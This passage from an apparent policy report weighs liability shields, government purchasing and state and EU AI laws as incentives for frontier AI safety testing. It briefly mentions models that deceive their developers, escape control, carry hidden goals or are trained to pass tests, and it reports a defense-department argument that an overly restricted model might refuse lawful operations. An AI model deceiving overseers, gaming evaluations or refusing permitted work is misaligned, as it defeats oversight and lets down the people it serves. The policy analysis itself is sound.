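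Ball also suggests limiting the shield to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. For larger disasters, the developer would get only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. The version with no protection above the threshold is a considerable improvement, because it would reward the developer with relief from smaller, more frequent claims, such as those over fraud and hacking, while keeping its full legal incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

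The private bodies would need to be independent of the developers that pay them (covered in a later section). Withdrawing a body's license would end protection from lawsuits for every developer it had certified, so officials might hesitate to punish a careless body with important clients.

### Immunity for publishing documents

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025). It would protect an AI developer from lawsuits over errors its product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. Congress had not enacted the bill by its proposed effective date of December 2025.

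To qualify for the protection, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product, and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, evaluations and known limits, and the model specification covers the product's default instructions. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

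The bill would reward documentation more than testing. A developer must describe its evaluations at least as rigorously as its peers describe theirs, but the bill doesn't list tests that developers must run. If no developer tests for a particular danger, none of them loses protection from lawsuits for that omission.

The bill also gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a serious new way for the product to fail. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity for later harm that results from the missing update. Like other duties to report, this rule gives the developer a reason not to look for new failures.

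The RISE Act does little to encourage costly safety research. Developers already have a commercial reason to reduce ordinary errors, because hospitals and law firms want reliable products. The bill covers professionals who use AI to serve clients, so it doesn't apply to terrorists who use a chatbot to build a virus.

### What survived in California's SB 813?

SB 813 started out much closer to Ball's idea. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. An early version would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators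 removed both the certification scheme and the presumption.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of the bill on September 9, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems. The law doesn't require developers to hire these organizations.

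The law does not shield developers from liability. In a suit over AI harm, an audit of the system to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the audit to the jury, but the jury doesn't have to give it any particular weight. Courts already consider whether a company followed its industry's safety standards, so this provision probably adds little. An audit could also help the victims if it found problems that the developer ignored.

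Failing to meet one of the law's standards also doesn't by itself make a developer liable. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

In California, therefore, a developer that wants protection in court has almost no added reason to buy an audit. It might still want one to reassure customers or insurers.

### A study in Virginia and a pilot in Connecticut

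Virginia's bill originally would have licensed verification organizations, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that became law in April 2026 only orders a study and gives developers no legal protection. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires a legislative commission to assess whether a licensing system is feasible, including what it would cost and whether anyone can measure the risks. The commission's report was due November 1, 2026.

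Connecticut went further with its AI law of May 27, 2026, which includes a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification organizations. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) summarizes the pilot's purpose as testing whether outside verifiers can help ensure compliance with the state's laws on AI and data privacy. A research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the results. Legislators also passed HB 5222, which contains a substantially similar version of the pilot.

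Taking part in the pilot is voluntary. Fathom, which campaigned for it, describes the benefit to a verified company as "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. That sounds closer to California's rule than to immunity, since evidence can help a company win a case but doesn't prevent one. The pilot could show whether developers will pay for verification when the legal benefit is this small.

All three states passed laws that give developers weaker protection than a full shield from lawsuits. This may be sensible while nobody has agreed what a competent safety audit includes, but so far none of these laws tests whether developers would do costly research in exchange for real protection.

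### Would a shield freeze the standard of care?

Courts normally treat compliance with regulations as the minimum a company must do, so a developer that meets every rule can still lose a lawsuit if a careful company would have done more. Under a strong liability shield, meeting the listed conditions is enough to protect the developer, so it has less reason to investigate new dangers that appear later.

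van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may choose to protect companies that comply with regulation, but they urge caution for this reason. Tort law lets a court consider what was reasonable in each case, including precautions that regulators hadn't thought of. Ball replies that competing private bodies could update their standards faster than a government agency.

He may be right about agencies, but courts are also slow. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements that set no precedent. By the time a court decided what a careful developer should have tested in 2026, the model would be obsolete. Shielding developers from lawsuits would therefore lose less useful guidance from courts than it seems, although the threat of a future lawsuit can still influence a developer today.

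### Insurance and shared liability

If developers can't or won't pay for the harm they cause, a government could increase their liability instead of reducing it, for example by making them buy insurance. Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. But that also gives the insurer a reason to demand safety tests, charge risky companies more, or refuse to cover them.

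Trout finds that some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. He recommends an insurance mandate for frontier developers that covers only catastrophes, ideally met through a single specialist insurer that the developers own together. He would not accept an insurer owned by just one developer, because the risk would stay inside the same company.

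In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Benjamin Friedman proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe too large for it and its insurer to cover, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would owe larger shares, much as American banks that take more risks pay more for deposit insurance. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals and share safety methods with them.

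Sharing the bill could leave a careful company owing billions for a disaster it had no power to prevent, since rivals don't normally let one another inspect unreleased models. Under a formula based on revenue or computing power, which Friedman suggests as inputs, a large, careful developer could also owe more than a small, reckless one. The shared bill would have to be enforceable against foreign developers, or they would gain an advantage.

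Nuclear power shows that a government can combine compulsory insurance, shared liability and a cap on what companies owe. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a common pool. The insurance and the pool together come to roughly $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that. Victims have a reliable source of money and the industry has a limit on its losses, but the public bears the risk of an accident that exceeds the cap.

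For AI, a cap on that scale would cover serious accidents but not a pandemic. It would still be a better bargain than immunity alone, because developers would have to show they could pay before getting any protection.

### The September 2026 dispute

On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress shouldn't give them one. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," he said (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

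Bessent combined two narrower requests from the companies into a demand for a "blank check". Days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development in an essay that asked the federal government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He was most likely asking for relief from antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on. Such relief would not stop an injured person from suing. But OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for harm.

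He repeated his position on CNBC the following week. He accused the companies of warning about a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a liability shield (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He added that they could slow down whenever they wanted.

Bessent is right that a general exemption would weaken developers' reasons to be careful. But liability can't do everything he expects, because an extinction-level disaster would leave nobody to sue, and even a much smaller one would cost more than any company could pay. Developers that slow down alone also lose ground to rivals, which is why Amodei wanted them to be able to coordinate. A government could remove antitrust obstacles to safety agreements without protecting developers from their victims' lawsuits.

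Bessent's opposition makes a federal liability shield less likely, though Congress could still pass one. States could also offer their own, because they write most tort law.

### What could a shield buy?

Protection from lawsuits suits an established test better than open-ended research. A court can check whether a developer ran the Active Site trial on a new model, using a method experts had already approved, before releasing it. It would struggle to decide whether a year of research into a model's hidden goals was good enough to deserve immunity, and a developer could qualify with a weak study. Immunity also wouldn't make up for the commercial cost of a long delay.

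For a known test, the protection could cover only claims of inadequate testing. Suppose a developer runs an approved biology trial and publishes the result. The law could stop plaintiffs from arguing that the developer should have tested more for the danger covered by the trial, while letting them argue that it ignored a bad result or released the model with poor safeguards. The developer in the earlier table would still have a reason to install the filter.

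Narrow protection is worth less to developers than broad protection, so they might not want it. Its value depends on how much they expect to pay without it, which is still uncertain for AI. Compulsory insurance or shared liability would raise that amount and make even narrow protection more attractive. A legislature that granted broad immunity first would have little left to offer in exchange for more testing later.

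## Can government purchasing reward safety research?

A government that doesn't want to pay cash or block lawsuits can use its own shopping. Agencies buy AI anyway, so they can favor developers that have done safety research. There are three main ways to do this:

| Tool | What the government promises | What a firm loses if it declines |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring preference | Extra points for bids from suppliers that meet a standard | Some chance of winning |
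| Minimum condition | To buy only from suppliers that meet the standard | All of its government business |
| Advance commitment | To buy a set amount of a product that doesn't exist yet, if someone develops it | Only the future sale |

A scoring preference matters only in close contests. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and reserves 10 points for developers that have run an approved biology trial. One developer skips the trial and scores 82. A rival that scores 76 on everything else can win with 86 if it runs the trial. A rival that scores 70 would reach only 80, so it has no reason to pay for the trial.

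With a minimum condition, a firm does the research if its profit from government business, V, is greater than the cost gap:

V > c − b.

This is the earlier inequality for a mandate, with V in place of the expected penalty. If the government is a defense supplier's only customer, V is the value of the whole company, so the condition is effectively a mandate. A developer with millions of other customers can refuse the condition and lose only the government's business.

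An advance commitment works much like the refrigerator prize, because the government pays only when a company delivers working units.

### Energy-efficient products

In April 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that qualified for Energy Star, a label the EPA had introduced a year earlier for machines that use little power when idle. A broader 2005 law requires agencies to choose a qualifying model when they buy any type of product that Energy Star or the Energy Department's efficiency list covers, unless none is available or the savings wouldn't justify the price.

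Most new computers soon carried the label. The federal government bought a huge number of computers, but it is unclear how much the order contributed to this, because the label was already spreading and manufacturers could add sleep features cheaply.

Better evidence comes from California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private environmental standard. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found in 2014 that private developers in those cities then used the standard more, and that more local builders and architects trained in it. The effect remained after the researchers tried several ways of correcting for the fact that such cities probably have more environmentally minded residents. So a public buyer can help create a market that private buyers join.

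Arbel expects something similar for AI. He proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give safety leaders priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data. He also argues that American efficiency incentives led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products, but cites no evaluation that measures this.

The comparison is imperfect because an efficient computer lowers the agency's own electricity bill, which gives the agency a reason to insist on efficiency. If an agency buys a chatbot whose developer has checked whether it helps people build viruses, the agency gets the same chatbot it would have got without the check, and the benefit goes to everyone else. Officials judged on price and performance may treat the safety condition as a nuisance.

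Purchasing rules also depend on the label being accurate. In 2010 GAO investigators submitted 20 fake products to Energy Star and got 15 certified, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. EPA began requiring independent laboratory tests the following year.

### Buying vaccines in advance

The best-known advance commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the program opened in 2009. Manufacturers had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return earned another $3.50 on the early doses.

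Each company's share of the fund depended on how much it agreed to supply. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the 200 million the donors wanted. That gave each a claim on $225 million, enough to cover the extra payment on about 64 million doses. The World Bank guaranteed the money, so the companies didn't have to worry that donors would change their minds once the factories were built.

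In a 2020 review, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years faster than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This one comparison can't prove that the commitment caused the difference, because the two vaccines had different supply problems.

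The program is weak evidence that advance purchasing leads to inventions. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and the two vaccines the program bought were close to approval when it opened. Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the subsidy overpaid two companies for products they had already developed. The money mostly bought factory capacity and a low long-term price.

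Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines, was much larger. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to six vaccine candidates. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA authorized the vaccine. It paid for the development of Moderna's vaccine and also ordered doses in advance. Companies could therefore start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

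The FDA authorized both vaccines that December, seven months after the program began. It authorized a third of the six candidates only in 2022 and never authorized two others. Buying several at once was still sensible. If the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, the estimate used earlier, the program would have paid for itself by reducing that cost by 0.1 percent. But nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the orders from the effects of the research funding and the enormous demand that any successful vaccine could expect.

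Arbel says Warp Speed used purchasing power as a regulatory lever. Pfizer's deal depended on an existing regulator, because the FDA decided whether the vaccine was good enough to trigger payment. A government buying AI would need someone to make that judgment.

Advance commitments would suit safety products sold by the unit, such as Delaney's device that lets a data center run AI models but not train them. A government could promise to buy 10,000 of them at a fixed price. Such a commitment doesn't suit a study of one company's model, because the government needs the study only once.

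### What federal AI buyers ask for

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, set the main American rules in two memos. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to test AI systems before choosing one, wherever practicable. Contracts must also let the agency keep testing afterward, and the supplier shouldn't see the test data, which makes it harder to train a model to pass. But these tests check whether the system suits the agency's own purpose. The memo's suggested criteria for scoring bids, such as open licenses, clear prices and software that works with other companies' products, are meant to keep agencies from depending on one supplier.

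The later memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires suppliers of language models to provide at least a policy on acceptable uses, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can also ask for the results of tests for political bias. The contract should treat these requirements as material, so that the agency can cancel it if the supplier refuses to fix a violation.

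Neither memo assigns fixed credit for safety evaluations. The later memo calls for a model card but doesn't require any particular test. A footnote lets agencies use the disclosures to compare bids if they announce this in advance. An agency could therefore award points for a biology trial today, but it has no instruction to do so.

The bias rules show how quickly purchasing conditions can spread. President Trump ordered them in July 2025, and by May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued instructions for putting them into its contracts. By contrast, EPA needed two to ten years to write a rule requiring chemical tests. Purchasing conditions can also disappear quickly. The budget office's memo on the bias rules expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

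### When the buyer wants fewer limits

A government can also use its purchasing power to make a developer loosen its own restrictions. The clearest example is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defense department.

In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

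On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models without the limits. The company refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

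The government's main argument is that officials accountable to voters should decide how the military fights. DW reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or to develop autonomous weapons without human involvement. Common Dreams quotes him calling "all lawful purposes" a "simple, commonsense request" that would keep Anthropic from endangering military operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, wrote that the company might disable or alter its model during a war. He also said its leaders had expected the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the argument most clearly, saying that a company may turn down the government's business but can't become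 part of military systems and keep a veto over lawful operations.

Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's side in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the department had not accepted an offer to work together on improving them. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation and would help the department move to another supplier.

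Two courts have reached opposite conclusions, under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found it undisputed that Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the department is running it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model might stop working during an operation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed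 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't remove the pressure, because a buyer can always give the next contract to a developer with fewer restrictions. The California court said the department is free to choose any AI supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised the same concerns.

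The dispute was about limits on use, and the department never asked Anthropic to do less research. But Anthropic said it had based its limits partly on how Claude performed in testing. If a developer can lose contracts for acting on bad test results, it has another reason not to look for them. The department could fairly reply that Anthropic was free to test and to warn, and that the dispute was over who should decide how to respond to the results.

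For a few months it looked as if civilian agencies might adopt the same position. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, published a draft contract clause. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause would have given the government a license to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting commercial terms. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* notes that the draft also barred systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", but didn't define the term. Developers build many safeguards into a model during training and can't easily remove them for one customer. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA dropped the broad license from its June version.

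### How much is federal business worth?

Anthropic's defense agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company announced annualized revenue of about $14 billion, so the agreement made up at most about 0.7 percent of its revenue. That share has presumably fallen since. Some federal sales bring in almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to agencies for $1.

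There seems to be no official total for federal spending on frontier models. A Brookings analysis put the maximum value of all federal AI contracts at about $4.6 billion in August 2023, most of it for defense. That figure is old, covers many kinds of AI and includes money that agencies might never spend.

Suppose half of a $100 million contract is profit, and credit for safety research raises a developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The credit is worth $10 million a year. That would cover the $650,000 gap for the biology trial 15 times over. It would pay for about one day of delay for the developer in the earlier example with $60 billion in revenue.

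A rule that covers contractors is much stronger. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least 10 times the value of the two-year agreement. This was a litigant's estimate of its own losses. The restrictions began immediately, but about four weeks later the California court blocked the ones it was reviewing. The appeals court in Washington had earlier called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company. Even so, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, so federal disapproval can worry buyers who have no federal contract.

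The government could require its contractors to buy AI only from developers that had run certain safety tests. GSA's proposed data rules are somewhat similar. They would apply to every company in the supply chain, including developers with no direct government contract, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. But small contractors would have trouble enforcing a testing requirement. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person software company that would have to vouch for its AI provider despite using the provider's model under standard terms it can't negotiate. It would be easier for the government to approve developers itself and publish a list.

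Congress would need to authorize any purchasing condition that applied to contractors' private business. The California court found that the law Hegseth had used gave him no power to stop defense contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

### Land, power and permits

Federal land and permits could be worth far more to developers than federal contracts. Suppose a new data center would earn its owner $5 billion a year in profit, and a federal site with quick permits would let it open six months sooner. The earlier opening would be worth $2.5 billion, more than any of the prizes or vouchers considered earlier.

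President Joe Biden tried to attach safety conditions to such a reward in January 2025, during his last week in office. He ordered the defense and energy departments each to find at least three sites where companies could build large AI data centers. The companies would have to pay the full cost and supply enough new clean power. They would also have to follow security standards and agree to work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating the national security risks of models at the site. The order left the tests to be specified in those agreements.

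Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025. His replacement order offers large data centers federal land, faster permits and financial support, and doesn't require testing of the models trained there. The Energy Department chose four sites that month. No company appears to have signed a lease under Biden's terms, so nobody knows whether developers would have accepted the testing requirement.

Even with those terms, the government would have rewarded safety tests by helping developers build more powerful systems sooner, because a data center provides computing power for any purpose. Such a reward is close to the general subsidy that can make a race more dangerous in Jensen and colleagues' model.

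The conditions would also be hard to enforce once the building was finished, because officials would hesitate to evict a tenant that had spent billions of dollars on it. They could instead charge a high rent and reduce it each year that the developer completed the agreed tests. The tests should cover all the developer's frontier models, wherever it trains them, because otherwise it could avoid the tests by keeping its most dangerous work on private land.

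## What do AI laws now require developers to test?

Unlike purchasing conditions, which apply only to developers that want a government's business, a law can cover every developer in its market. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Such laws can require four kinds of work: publishing a policy on how the developer will handle dangers, evaluating a model, submitting to an outside test of the model or the company, and researching an open question.

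| Law | Policy | Evaluation | Outside test | Open research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Only what the developer's policy promises | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Only what the developer's policy promises | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Only what the developer's policy promises | Yearly audit of the company, without testing the model | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes | Yes | Often | No, but the code asks for open-ended testing |

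The laws also differ in whom they cover and how much they can fine:

| Law | Main duties cover | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations, from companies with revenue over $500 million | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Same | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat |
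| Illinois | Same | January 2027, with policy and audit duties from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat |
| EU | Generally, models trained with over 10²⁵ calculations | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

### California enforces the developer's own promises

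SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control.

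California's SB 53 doesn't list any tests that developers must run. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages models that only its own staff use. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it did under the framework and their results.

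A developer can be fined up to $1 million for skipping a biology trial like Active Site's, but only if it promised in its framework to run one for every new model. That gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer can also drop a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The $1 million fine is also small. It would close the $650,000 gap for the biology trial in the earlier example only if the chance of being fined were above 65 percent. For the example developer with $60 billion in annual revenue, it equals about nine minutes of sales. The real penalty could be larger, because one careless release might involve several violations and bring bad publicity.

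Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that a duty to disclose test results, without a duty to test, will discourage testing. SB 53 softens this effect for tests of deception. A developer must report an AI model that deceives it in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception occurred in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Researchers can therefore look for deceptive behavior without filing an incident report each time they find some. The results may still have to go into the public summary if the evaluation was part of the developer's framework, which is a reason to leave exploratory tests out of the framework.

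Developers face lighter reporting requirements for unreleased models. A developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to outsiders. For models it uses internally, it sends the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. A developer could therefore keep its most capable model inside the company for a year without telling the public anything about it.

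SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so federal purchasing terms could override some of the state's requirements.

### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger than the amended law. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced the bill's text with a close copy of California's SB 53.

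The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* adds requirements that California's version lacks. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Each must also pay a share of the cost of the state office that administers the law, which makes the office less dependent on annual budgets than the foundation that was supposed to pay for children's drug studies.

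A large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, owners and contacts but not safety. Illinois has a similar rule. The version of the Illinois bill that the state senate first passed set a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a statement.

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

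The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, and nobody has to test the model. The auditor should notice if the developer committed to a biology trial in its framework and didn't run it. But a developer that committed only to a short multiple-choice test could pass the audit by running that test.

Two other New York bills would go further. New York State Senate's *S10456* (2026) would require the state to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The other bill sets rules for outside verifiers and would let developers choose their own verifiers until 2029. Minimum standards would fix the main weakness of the present laws, because a developer could no longer avoid a test by leaving it out of its framework. Officials could also update the standards when a test went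 out of date, without needing new legislation.

### Europe requires evaluations

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that directly requires developers to evaluate their models. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. Developers must test their models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks they find.

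A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed, although Meta refused in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer normally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. It must also send a report to the Commission's AI Office and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. If a model fails the developer's own criteria, the developer may not release it until it has reduced the risk.

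The code lists trials like Active Site's, which it calls "human uplift studies", as one of several acceptable methods. It doesn't require them, so a developer may be able to comply with cheaper benchmarks. Companies mostly left out the expensive studies under the EU's chemical rules, and the same could happen here unless the AI Office objects.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. A developer can be punished just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

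These penalties are large enough to change a developer's decisions. A 3 percent fine would be $1.8 billion for the developer with $60 billion in revenue. A one-in-2,800 chance of that fine would be enough to justify the biology trial, and about a 14 percent chance would justify a month's delay that costs $250 million in profit. But if losing ground to rivals adds ten times that cost, as it did in Gan's model, even a fine that was certain would be too small, and only the threat to block sales might work.

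The AI Office may lack the staff to carry out these threats. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Does any of these laws require research?

None of these rules requires developers to investigate an open research question. The EU code comes closest because signatories must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior in their evaluations. This testing could lead to real discoveries, but developers have to study only their own models. They don't have to work on general problems, such as finding a better way to detect hidden goals in AI systems.

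Legislators were probably right not to require research on unsolved safety problems, because officials would struggle to tell a serious attempt from a superficial one.

The states' decision not to require known tests is harder to defend, because such tests are the kind of work best suited to a mandate. One defense is that any test named in a statute would soon be obsolete, as the 2025 biology trial already is. A regulator could deal with that if it had the power to update the list of required tests and staff who understood them.

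### Is voluntary federal review a license?

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Developers can give officials access up to 30 days before release, and the order says it creates no licensing requirement.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the United States now has a licensing system for AI models in practice.

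The argument describes developers' incentives well. A company may legally refuse a review, but it now knows that officials can take a model off the market, so it would be unwise to treat the review as optional. In the earlier example, 19 days without a new model would cost the developer about $160 million in profit, or 160 times California's largest fine for a single violation.

But one withdrawal and one request don't amount to a regular system. A licensing law would specify which models need approval, what a developer must show, how long officials have to decide and how to appeal. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information. This arrangement could be the worst one for encouraging safety research, because developers face much of the uncertainty of licensing without learning which studies would satisfy the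 government. They might also hesitate to show officials a worrying result if the response could be a sudden ban.

Publishing the test questions would let developers train their models to pass them and let attackers see which dangers worry the government. These risks justify keeping the questions secret, but not the testing procedure.

### What Congress has proposed

Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026, but members of both parties were working on proposals.

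| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a House draft from June | Developers, under their own published frameworks | Impose penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules |
| Senate duty-of-care draft, under negotiation in September | Disputed | Demand proof of reasonable precautions, and block an unsafe model's release |
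| Democrats' plans, reported in November | Independent testers | Not yet specified |

The House draft has the same $500 million revenue threshold as the state laws and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its daily penalty is much stronger, and a developer that ignored the law for a year could owe $365 million. But the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the national standards.

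The Senate draft would give the government more power over dangerous models, including the power to block their release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to request proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants developers to work with government experts on testing. When Stan wrote, the negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the tests.

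A general duty of care would cover dangers that officials had not thought to list. It would give developers a reason to investigate them, but leave developers guessing how much research was enough. If officials could also block releases, a developer that guessed too low could be prevented from releasing its model.

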